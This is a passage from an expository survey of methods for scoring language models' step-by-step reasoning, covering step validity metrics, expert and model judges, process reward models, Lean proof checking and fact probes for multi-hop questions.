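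That second version is easy to apply because it needs only an answer key. For the same reason, it shares a weakness with final-answer scoring, which is that a bad step gets a high score if it tends to lead to the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier say such steps are the main reason validity and utility scores disagree. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained to score steps did much better when its good examples had to meet both criteria instead of one.

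*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReasonEval, which scores each step on only two criteria, validity and redundancy. A redundant step is correct but does nothing to solve the problem. A trained model estimates the probability that a step is correct and useful ("positive") and the probability that it is correct but unneeded ("neutral"). The step's validity score is the sum of the two, and its redundancy score is the neutral probability. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, the step scores 0.9 for validity and 0.2 for redundancy, and the remaining 0.1 is the estimated probability that it is wrong.

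When Xia and colleagues applied ReasonEval to models specialised in mathematics, higher final-answer accuracy did not always come with better steps on hard problems.

### From verdicts to a score

Nwadike and colleagues define two ways to combine verdicts. Suppose there are N traces, trace j has T_j steps, and v_{j,t} is 1 if step t of trace j passes the check and 0 if it fails. The *step validity rate* (SVR) is the share of valid steps in each trace, averaged over the traces:

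SVR = (1/N) Σ_j [(1/T_j) Σ_t v_{j,t}]

The *verified solution rate* (VSR) is the share of traces in which every step is valid. Multiplying the verdicts gives 1 for a trace with no failures and 0 for any other:

VSR = (1/N) Σ_j [Π_t v_{j,t}]

For example, suppose one trace has four valid steps out of five and another has only valid steps. Their shares of valid steps are 0.8 and 1, so the step validity rate is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. The products of their step scores are 0 and 1, so the verified solution rate is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

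The step validity rate can be high even when half of the solutions contain an error. The verified solution rate reveals this, but it scores a trace with one wrong step as zero, the same as a trace that is wrong throughout. It also falls quickly as traces get longer. If each step independently has a 99% chance of passing, a five-step trace passes about 95% of the time and a 100-step trace about 37% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly fails 1% of valid steps would reject most flawless 100-step solutions.

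ReasonEval scores whole solutions similarly to the verified solution rate. It takes the lowest validity score of any step as the solution's validity, and the highest redundancy score as its redundancy. If every validity score is either 0 or 1, taking the lowest gives the same result as multiplying them.

All of these rules apply only to the steps a solution includes. If a model wrote "Lincoln died in 1865" and stopped, it would score 1 on both of Nwadike and colleagues' measures without answering the question. They recommend reporting step validity alongside final-answer accuracy, which catches that case, but a solution can also reach the right answer and leave out the argument that justifies it. A judge will catch that omission only if it also checks whether the steps are enough to support the conclusion.

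### Levels of evidence

Nwadike and colleagues also grade the evidence that a study offers when it claims to have measured reasoning:

- **Level 0:** The study reports only whether final answers were right. This shows how well the model did the task.
- **Level 1:** The study also provides the traces but does not test them. It can report how long they were or how often the model used a tool, but not whether the steps were correct.
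- **Level 2:** The study checks the traces and reports a measure of their validity, such as SVR or VSR, together with final-answer accuracy.

Benchmarks that score only by exact match are at Level 0. A study that also publishes the model's reasoning is at Level 1, but it can look more convincing than it should because nobody has checked that reasoning.

Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof through a proof checker, to a model judge with a rubric, which they regard as weaker evidence. Both qualify for Level 2, so a reader still has to find out how the steps were checked. Level 2 does not cover faithfulness, for which Nwadike and colleagues recommend a separate test.

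They want benchmark makers to do much of the work in advance by releasing a program that generates new questions, a standard checker and a fixed format for the steps. If a benchmark cannot support such checks, they would describe it as a test of task performance, not strong evidence of reasoning.

### Scoring without reference steps

In free-form scoring, the judge has a rubric but no list of steps that the solution should contain. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and gave it the question, a model's full response, the right answer and a rubric based on Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria. The rubric replaces validity with "faithfulness", which they use to mean internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. The judge marks the whole trace from 1 to 5 on each criterion. To get a score from 0 to 1, they subtract 1 from each mark, divide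 by 4 and average the results, so marks of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give 0.75.

They tested nine small open models and scored only each model's most confident traces, measuring confidence by the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two of the models tied at 63.6% on final answers, but one scored 94.0 out of 100 for reasoning and the other 77.5. Phi-4-Reasoning got 79.3% of its most confident answers right and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 77.1%, but Phi-4-Reasoning scored 69.7 for reasoning and the DeepSeek model 88.5. Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's confident traces had correct answers surrounded by degenerate text.

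The judge's marks were within one point of human marks 78% of the time. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, though the differences between models are large. The four criteria also overlapped. Marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility were strongly correlated, at 0.90 to 0.98, and only factuality was fairly independent. The three correlated marks may all reflect one overall judgment of the logic.

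Free-form methods can also disagree with one another. Pathak and colleagues scored traces with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. Its scores correlated with the rubric's at only 0.15 across all traces, but at 0.78 among the most confident ones. Two studies that both report "reasoning quality" may therefore be measuring different things, especially on a model's less confident work.

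### Scoring against a reference

Reference-based scoring starts with a list of what a solution must establish. Zheng and colleagues built ReasoningMath-Plus, a set of 150 problems in Chinese and English that require combining several constraints or constructing something, with little routine calculation. For each problem they wrote a *minimal reasoning skeleton*, a short list of assertions that they consider necessary and together sufficient for the answer. The skeletons have two to ten assertions, with an average of 4.65. A solution can use different wording and more steps than the skeleton, but it must make the same assertions.

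In one of the published problems, the task is to find the highest-scoring calculation using the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30, with a target of 6. Each addition or subtraction earns one point, each multiplication or division earns two, and reaching the target earns six more. The skeleton has four steps: treat the task as a choice of operations, prefer multiplication and division, work through the combinations to find the best, and check that the result is correct and the score is the maximum.

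The reference solution gives (78 ÷ 2 ÷ 13) + (91 − 1) ÷ 30, which earns 14 points, as the maximum. But (30 × 1) ÷ ((78 × 2 − 91) ÷ 13) also equals 6 and uses each number once. It has four multiplications and divisions and one subtraction, so it earns 15. A model that found this better answer would not match the answer key. One faulty item does not discredit a benchmark of 150, but it illustrates the risk that a reference used for grading may not meet its own standard. Here the skeleton requires solvers to verify the maximum, but the reference solution includes no proof of it.

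The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each step of a model's solution with the skeleton and marks it 1 or 0. A fixed formula called HCRS (Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score) then turns the marks into a score out of 10:

HCRS = base score − length penalty − first-error penalty, with a minimum of 0

The base score is 10 times the share of valid steps. The length penalty is 4r·e^r, where r is the difference between the number of steps in the solution and in the reference, divided by the number in the reference. This penalty is one and a half times as large if the solution is shorter than the reference, but it never exceeds 3. The first-error penalty is 5 points if the first step is wrong, shrinks as the first error comes later, and is zero if that error comes after step 25. Zheng and colleagues based this schedule on where models made their first errors, most often between steps 3 and 5.

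Suppose the reference has five steps. A flawless five-step solution scores 10. A flawless eight-step solution has r = 0.6, which would give a penalty of 4.4, but the penalty is capped at 3, so it scores 7. Any flawless solution about 47% longer than the reference loses 3 points. This fits poorly with Zheng and colleagues' statement that the skeleton does not prescribe how a model should write.

Suppose a five-step solution has an error only in its first step. Its base score is 8, and the first-error penalty subtracts 5, leaving 3 out of 10. Its step validity rate is 0.8. The penalty is heavy because an early mistake often affects everything after it, but the formula applies the penalty even when no later step uses the mistaken one.

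### What the scores on ReasoningMath-Plus show

Zheng and colleagues tested 14 models and report that the best scored 5.8 out of 10 for final answers, while a "holistic" score averaged 4.36. They conclude that scores based only on answers can overestimate how robust a model's reasoning is. But they are comparing the best model on one measure with the average model on another, and the holistic score combines process and answers, with 70% from HCRS and 30% from the final answer.

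The gap is smaller in like-for-like comparisons. The models gave 996 right answers in 2,100 attempts, an average answer score of about 4.7. Removing the answer component from the 4.36 leaves an average HCRS of about 4.2. The best answer score was 5.8, and the best HCRS was 4.89, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even this gap comes from the penalties, which lowered the models' scores by about 2.7 to 3.2 points. So before deductions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had roughly 7.6 points or more for the validity of its steps, well above the best answer score. Most of its steps were valid even though it got many answers wrong, as one would expect when a single bad step can ruin an answer. Whether process scores are above or below answer scores depends on how much the formula deducts for an early error or an unusual length, so the gap by itself is weak evidence that models reason worse than their answers suggest.

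The figures for individual solutions are more useful. Of the 996 solutions with right answers, 66 (6.6%) had an HCRS of 3 or less. Zheng and colleagues call these lucky guesses. Some probably were, but a five-step solution with one wrong step at the start would also fall in this group. Someone would have to read it to find out whether the error mattered.

### When a valid solution takes another route

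A reference solution is most likely to mislead when a correct solution differs from it. In the Game of 24, the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 7 have another solution: 5 + 7 = 12, 6 − 4 = 2, 12 × 2 = 24. Only its first step matches the solution given earlier. A program that compares steps with that earlier solution would mark the other two wrong, while a program that checks whether 24 is still reachable would pass all three. Lee and Hockenmaier note that rule-based matching works where a program can represent the solution as a simple graph, as in arithmetic word problems, but does not extend well to harder mathematics or common sense.

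A skeleton accepts more valid solutions than exact matching does because it lists assertions and ignores wording. But a valid solution that doesn't need one of those assertions still fails. Whoever writes the skeleton can reduce this risk by making the assertions more general, as in the six-number problem, where almost any serious attempt would treat the task as a choice of operations. However, a general assertion is easy to satisfy with poor reasoning. A skeleton works best when every correct solution must make the same assertions.

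A free-form judge can accept any solution whose steps are valid, but without a list of required arguments, it can overlook a missing one, such as the proof that no other answer is possible. Giving the judge the correct answer helps it detect that a solution is wrong, but may also make it more likely to accept bad steps that lead to that answer.

Zheng and colleagues compared these approaches with the marks of three human graders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the same judge's agreement with the graders was 0.436 with the full reference and 0.608 with only the final answer. The researchers suggest that without the full reference, the judge was better at recognising valid alternative routes.

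This is surprising, because the human graders used the skeletons, and seven of their ten points depended on how many skeleton steps a solution covered. But the other three depended on the final answer, and the judge without the reference was instructed to recheck its verdicts if the solution's answer did not match the key. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from rewarding right answers rather than from judging the steps better. The result is still a reason to test a reference-based judge against people before assuming that more guidance makes it more accurate.

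### Errors that never reach the answer

Modern reasoning models try an idea, find a problem, go back to an earlier point and try something else. Their traces can be very long. QwQ-32B, for example, averaged 456 steps on problems from the AIME mathematics contest. Many of the errors in these traces are in approaches that the model later dropped.

Lee and colleagues measured how often this happens. Four of them first labelled 31 traces by hand and found that people could apply the scheme consistently. They then used language models to label 1,260 traces from five models, containing about 248,000 steps. They also used language models to judge whether the reasoning steps in the mathematics and science traces were correct. They followed the links from each wrong step to see whether it contributed to the final answer.

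In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps never connected to the final answer. This was especially common where the model had backtracked. Another 14.4% led to a wrong final answer, which a final-answer check would already have failed. Step-level scoring has the most to add for the remaining 6.0%, which fed into a right answer, but a plain count of errors doesn't separate these steps from the other two groups.

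Suppose two traces each have eleven reasoning steps, three of them wrong. In the first, the model spends five steps on a substitution that includes all three errors, abandons it, and then reaches the answer in six valid steps. In the second, the answer depends on all three wrong steps. Both have a step validity rate of 73% and neither counts as a verified solution, even though the first contains a complete and correct argument. Lee and Hockenmaier point out in their survey that a single score per step cannot distinguish an error the model later fixed from one it left in place.

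A better procedure for long traces is to start at the final answer, follow the links backward, and calculate validity only for the steps that support that answer. The first trace in the example would then score six out of six. Errors in other steps are worth recording in a separate figure, since they show how much effort the model wasted and how well it detected its mistakes. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that step-by-step evaluation should track how errors spread to later steps.

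This procedure depends heavily on the links. If the software misses one link in a chain, a wrong step that supported the answer will look unused, so missed links would push the 79.6% upward. On the hand-labelled traces, the software's links scored 0.646 on F1, a measure that falls below 1 when links are missed or falsely added. The software scored 0.869 against 30 of its own results that the researchers had corrected by hand, but people who edit a machine's output may leave some of its errors in. The margin is large enough that most errors probably do go unused, though the exact percentage is less certain. The models are all open ones from 2024 and 2025.

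Some abandoned lines of thought also matter to the answer. If a chemist identifies a salt by ruling out the alternatives, a mistake in ruling out thallium carbonate could make the conclusion wrong. The links have to include this kind of dependence, or the scorer will discard steps that support the answer.

Deliberately false assumptions also need separate treatment. To prove there is no largest whole number, a person can suppose there is one, add 1 to it and reach a contradiction. The supposition is false, and so are some of the statements that follow from it, but the proof is sound. Lee and colleagues found 161 such proofs by contradiction and 2,514 places where a model worked through cases by assuming one after another. The judge should check whether each of these steps follows from its assumption and, when the model works through cases, whether it has covered them all.

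A scorer can't simply ignore the steps that a model doubted, because the doubts are only partly reliable. On the mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of the steps that a reasoning model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 45.6% of those it commented on unfavourably. Of the steps that models explicitly corrected, 64% were right before the correction and 84% were right after it.

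Zheng and colleagues' method avoids most of this by scoring a list of steps that the model writes after it has finished thinking. The list is short and should contain few dead ends, so SVR and VSR are easier to interpret. These scores can show whether the model can present a valid solution, but the model may have found its answer in some other way.

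## Who checks the steps: experts, other models and proof checkers

Every score for a written solution depends on judgments of its individual steps, so it is only as reliable as whoever or whatever makes those judgments. A human expert, another model or a proof checker can judge the steps. A proof checker is a program that accepts an argument only if each inference follows fixed rules.

### Where experts agree

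PRM800K is an influential early set of step labels, which OpenAI collected to train a model to score steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step in a GPT-4 version's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also moves the solution forward, and every other step is negative. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. In nearly all of the work, they stopped at the first negative step. PRM800K has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

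Before joining the main phase, each labeller marked 30 solutions for which the researchers had already decided which steps could reasonably count as wrong. OpenAI admitted people who agreed with those decisions at least 75% of the time. This threshold shows how much disagreement OpenAI would accept when admitting labellers, but it does not measure the accuracy of the finished labels.

The researchers mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these fooled their current scoring model. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. The training set therefore contains few examples of a bad step followed by a right answer, which final-answer scoring misses.

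*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests checkers against expert labels. Each of its 3,400 test cases is a mathematics problem with a written solution, and the checker has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. One problem asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get 208. It then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and ends with n = 28. The correct identity, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), gives 152. The later steps follow from the false identity, so the checker gets credit only for naming the step that introduced it.

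For ProcessBench, three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution alongside a reference solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth expert until three gave the same verdict. They discarded solutions that never got three matching verdicts, and about 30% of all solutions were removed during labelling. Among those that remained, the first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions in Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets. The published labels are more reliable than one expert's opinion would be, partly because the most disputed solutions were removed. A high score on ProcessBench is therefore little evidence of how a checker would handle such solutions.

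Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts also found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. The solutions came from open models released in 2024, some very small, so the figures do not describe current AI systems.

Looking only for the first error avoids disputes about later steps that follow correctly from it, but that error may be trivial. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read each proof to the end and separate *fatal* errors, which invalidate the proof, from *recoverable* ones, such as a slip in notation. This takes longer, but it lets a tester distinguish a checker that missed a typo from one that missed a fatal error.

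Outside mathematics, experts disagree more about what is true. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected expert comments on errors in medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with formal grammar rules. In surgery, law and Lojban, at least two specialists checked each sentence of arguments written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In surgery, 20% of the sentences drew an objection from exactly one specialist, as did 17% in contract law and 23% in the law of evidence. The researchers left these sentences out of their tests.

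In another part of the collection, two clinicians answered each of 319 medical exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 of the questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the exam's key. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in medical practice, since most of the clinicians were British and the exam was American. It is hard to say which step of a diagnosis is wrong when qualified people disagree about the diagnosis itself.

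Experts are also better at noticing that something is wrong than at identifying the error. Recchia and colleagues gave programmers explanations of why a piece of code did or didn't work. The programmers correctly judged whether an explanation had reached the right verdict on the code 92% of the time. When an explanation was wrong, their account of the problem matched the reference account in 60% of cases. In a separate set of explanations that reached the right verdict for bad reasons, the match rate fell to 26%. These match rates are not pure detection rates, because a model judged the matches and two people can describe the same bug differently. But the drop suggests that people find faulty reasoning harder to see when its conclusion is correct.

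### Models that score steps

Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K to estimate the probability that each step in a solution is correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. They then had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and used the reward model to pick one for each problem. The chosen solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where the model chose among 100 solutions, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

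Those results show that step labels help to find right answers. They don't show directly how often the model spots a wrong step, which is what ProcessBench measures. Its score, F1, combines the accuracy on flawed solutions (E) with the accuracy on correct ones (C):

F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

A checker that passes everything has E = 0 and C = 100%, so its F1 is 0. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, found the first error in 14.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions (E) and passed 73.0% of the correct ones (C). Its F1 is 23.8, far below the ordinary average of 43.6, because F1 is low when either E or C is low.

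The table shows average scores over all four problem sets. The model judges are general language models with instructions to name the first error.

| Checker | Kind | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model, automatic labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Model judge | 71.5 |
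| GPRM-14B (November 2026) | Process reward model that reads ahead | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Model judge | 87.9 |

Math-Shepherd's developers avoided human labelling by labelling each step with its estimated chance of leading to the right answer. This method can reward bad steps, which probably explains part of Math-Shepherd's low score, though the models in the table also differ in other ways. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports very low ProcessBench scores for a model trained on machine-made labels.

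*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these, gives the model the later steps and its own earlier verdicts when it judges a step. Most process reward models use only what came before the step, so they may flag an unusual step that later turns out to be necessary. In the paper's analysis, a version without the later steps flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, and adding them cut this to 15.7%. GPRM still performs worse than o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Including the later steps also carries a risk, because they contain the final answer, which could bias the model's judgment of earlier steps.

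Harder problems lower all these scores. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. The labelling took more than 500 hours of expert labour. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7. The weaker checkers failed mainly because they marked nearly every step correct.

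Stronger models have the same tendency on university mathematics. Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on 888 proofs, selected partly because an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts on them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more even, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. Its rejection rate fell to 55.1% when it also had to identify the real problem, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were for the wrong reason. Model judges can also be right by luck, and a test that counts only their verdicts will not detect it.

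### Right answers that hide bad steps

In ProcessBench, 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions end in a wrong answer, so a model that solves the problem itself can tell that something went wrong without reading the steps. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test without this clue by turning sound solutions to grade-school and competition problems into 1,001 flawed versions that keep the right answer.

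The researchers damaged the reasoning in four ways. Some versions lack an essential step, and others have their steps in random order. For a third group, the researchers deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information missing from the question. For the rest, Gemini 3 Flash wrote circular arguments that assert the answer in grand language, such as one in which the number of toy trucks in a collection is "axiomatically mandated to be 20".

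Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, with instructions to reserve 3 for flawless reasoning. The worked examples they were given included a solution with shuffled steps that earned 1. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. Each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. But when flawed solutions had right answers, OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2% of them and GPT-5 caught 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

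Sun and colleagues gave 195 American adults the same kinds of task. The adults solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers. The gap between those two scores was much smaller than it was for any of the models, but the adults worked only on grade-school problems, while the models also worked on competition problems and did worse on them.

Some of the flaws are debatable. A solution that goes from "40 miles remain" to "he travelled 25 miles" without writing "40 − 15 = 25" skips a step, but many teachers would let it pass, and the human graders did little better than chance on such omissions. The truck solution is circular in style, but it does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make up the 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra turned that phrase into the equation t + 2t = 60, credited the student with it and gave full marks. This was too generous,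 but it is a smaller error than it looks. The shuffled solutions are better evidence, because the instructions had shown the models how to mark them.

To find out why models miss the flaws, the researchers first had another model classify the graders' written reasoning. Often a grader solved the problem, found the same answer, and then overlooked the bad step or made up a justification for it. This evidence is limited because the classification matched human labels on only about 74% of a sample, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. So the researchers also examined the internals of four open models.

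A model computes lists of numbers, called activations, at every word it reads. Sun and colleagues recorded these at the end of each solution, just before the model began grading it, and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether the reasoning was sound. The training examples were sound solutions that the model had passed and flawed ones that it had caught. For GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds. It was right less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had passed.

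That result is weaker than it sounds, because soundness and the model's verdict always coincide in the training examples. The probe may have learned to predict the verdict, in which case it would be bound to fail on the fooled cases. A second probe avoids this problem because its training data included fooled cases with the correct label, but it still did hardly better than chance on them. Either the model had not detected the flaw by then, or its activations represented the flaw in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

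Similar probes tracked the model while it wrote its assessment. When the model was fooled, the estimated probability that it represented the solution as sound rose from near 50% at the start to above 80% just before the verdict.

The last experiment tested whether the right answer causes the lenient verdict. The researchers took solutions that a model had wrongly accepted and added 1 to the final answer, changing 20 to 21, for example. They ran the model on the altered text and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original text and replaced the activations there with the saved ones, a technique called *patching*. The text still contained the right answer, but the model processed that answer as if it were wrong.

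When Sun and colleagues patched every layer, the verdict changed in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Patching a single layer changed it in 14% to 47%. The answer therefore influences the verdict on the reasoning. But a solution with a wrong last line should fail anyway, so a changed verdict does not prove that the model had noticed the original flaw. They suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards right answers, but they did not test this.

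Process reward models are built to judge steps, but they have the same weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught only 49% of the solutions with a missing step. Each remaining step can look fine by itself. If the training labels came from a model that continued each solution, a strong model could also fill in the missing step and make the next one look good.

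Claude Fable 5's score suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Anyone planning to use a model judge can test it the same way, on flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

### Proof checkers and the translation problem

A proof assistant such as Lean receives a statement and a proof in a formal language, and checks that its rules permit every inference. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give two reasons why a machine can do this. Each step has exactly one meaning, and the proof consists of parts with explicit premises and conclusions. The question about Lincoln and the aeroplane takes a few lines:

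```
theorem lincoln (died flight : Nat) (rode : Prop)
    (h1 : died = 1865) (h2 : flight = 1903)
    (rule : rode → flight ≤ died) : ¬ rode := by
  intro h
  have := rule h
  omega
```

The first three lines state the theorem that Lincoln did not ride, given the two dates and the rule that a person can ride only if the first flight came no later than that person's death. The proof assumes that he did ride, uses the rule to get 1903 ≤ 1865, and calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, which finds the contradiction. If someone replaces 1865 with 1910, there is no contradiction and Lean reports an error. If someone replaces it with 1885, which is also the wrong year, Lean still accepts the proof, because a proof checker tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true.

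When a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof almost certainly establishes the statement as written. A rejection is weaker evidence that the proof is wrong, because a valid proof can fail if it skips a detail that the software can't fill in.

The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into a formal statement. In the earlier problem, the answer was that |a| + |b| + |c| can be at most 17. A careless translator might state only that some a, b and c satisfy the conditions with |a| + |b| + |c| = 17. Lean would accept a proof of that, even though the statement omits the hard part, that no larger value is possible. A model translating a guessed solution into Lean might also supply the missing argument itself. The accepted proof would then show that the answer is right, but not that the original solution had justified it.

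Formalizing a research result can also take months or years of expert effort, even with AI assistance, according to Barkallah and colleagues. They note that the libraries of formal definitions do not yet cover much of modern research mathematics.

Writing formal proofs from scratch has become much easier for AI models during 2026. In March, *FormalProofBench* (2026) tested models on writing Lean-style formal proofs of graduate-level mathematics, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 33.5%. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems in a benchmark of Rust programs, with a median time of 3.4 minutes. The two results don't measure progress on the same task, because the subjects differ. The Rust benchmark's reference proofs had also been public since May, though in a different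 formal system.

A machine-checked proof about a program establishes only the theorem as stated. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't rule out such crashes on larger inputs, or show that the program computes the right results. A person still has to read the theorem to know what the proof covers.

The work on Rust began with formal statements about code, but a benchmark of ordinary written solutions has to translate each solution into formal statements first. As a compromise, Barkallah and colleagues propose having a model rewrite a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. Dependencies between modules may not be circular. A model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.

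In one olympiad proof, an early lemma states that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. This substitution is easy to miss in a long proof, but a checker caught it when shown only the stated premise and the conclusion drawn from it, because it had little else to examine.

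Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a model judge that read the whole proof. On Hard2Verify, both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. The modular method also found more of the errors in 100 research papers whose authors had later acknowledged mistakes. The rewriting can distort the original, so the researchers added an optional round in which a model compares the two versions and corrects differences. Because a model still gives the verdicts, the method lacks the certainty of a Lean proof.

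### Choosing a checker for the subject

Proof checkers suit software and the parts of mathematics that formal libraries already cover, provided someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original question. For contest mathematics, where a reference proof and marking scheme usually exist, model judges are often good enough. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three cheap judges this material and compared their verdicts with human pass or fail decisions. Two of the three agreed with people about as well as leading models did. People had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges accepted.

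Relying on one verdict from a small model is riskier than its average accuracy suggests. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found small open models at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again, so it is worth having them judge each proof several times. Failing a proof after a single rejection catches more bad proofs but also fails more good ones, so whether to use that rule depends on which mistake does more harm.

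In graduate mathematics, experts are a less consistent standard. *GTBench* (2026) covers graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two of its experts agreed at 0.77 on answers to one style of prompt and at 0.48 on answers to another. A model judge agreed with experts at between 0.48 and 0.64. The judge was weak at classifying errors and sometimes mistook a subtly false definition for a wrong choice of method. A sensible division of labour at this level is for models to flag suspicious steps and an expert to decide whether each one is fatal.

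In law and medicine, several experts should mark each solution, and the spread of their marks should appear beside the average. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that the highest and lowest marks reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. GPT-5.4-mini's marks fell within that spread. It was an acceptable substitute for a human reviewer, as measured against a single expert's reference marks, on solutions written by people but not on those written by models. A judge that has passed a test on students' work may therefore need another test before it grades AI systems. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends ProcessBench's task of finding the first wrong step from mathematics to the natural sciences, so a tester can check a judge on the subject it will grade.

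Questions that depend on looked-up facts need a mixture of checkers. *PRO-Step* (2026) studied systems that answer questions by searching for documents, and compared one model's step labels with those of a stronger model. On the same scale, their agreement was 0.82 on whether an answer was right, 0.52 on whether a search was useful, and only 0.12 on whether a passage of reasoning added anything new. Reasoning passages made up just a tenth of the sample, so the last figure is rough. Most of the checking for the Lincoln question doesn't need either model's opinion, because a reliable source can confirm the two years and a program can compare them.

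## Testing the stored facts a question depends on

To find out whether a model has stored the years in its trace, the tester has to ask it about each fact separately, using a question called a *fact probe*. Checking the years against a reliable source shows only whether they are correct.

Fact probes are most useful for *multi-hop questions*, which can be answered only by combining two or more facts. The Lincoln question requires comparing two dates. Others form a chain, such as "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A person has to find the year, 1984, before looking up the host. Each link is a *hop*, and the intermediate answer, here 1984, is the *bridge*.

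### Right answers with a fact missing

The 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. A model can give this answer without knowing when Johansson was born, because she is an American actress whose name often appears near the name of her country. The United States is also a good default guess, since no country has hosted the Summer Games more often.

Word association is easier to spot when it leads to a wrong answer. In an example from *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024), a model was told that Emily is a wolf and that sheep are afraid of wolves. When asked what Emily was afraid of, it answered "sheep", although the text doesn't say what she fears.

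Multiple-choice questions can also be answered by elimination. For example, the question might be which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, with hydrogen, helium, carbon and radon as the options. The answer is radon, because Tesla died at 86 and radon's atomic number is 86. But a model can reach that answer without either number, because the other three elements have atomic numbers of 1, 2 and 6, and it only has to rule out that Tesla died as a small child.

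A model can still use these routes when it is given documents that contain the facts. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined WikiHop and HotpotQA, two sets of questions designed to require several documents. A program that scored each sentence separately, and so could not combine facts, located the answer for more than half of the questions. The researchers note that this may overstate the problem for HotpotQA, where one sentence can contain several plausible answers.

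### Comparing facts with answers

The remedy is to ask the full question and each fact probe, then count how often the results agree. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| | Every fact probe passed | At least one failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Full question wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
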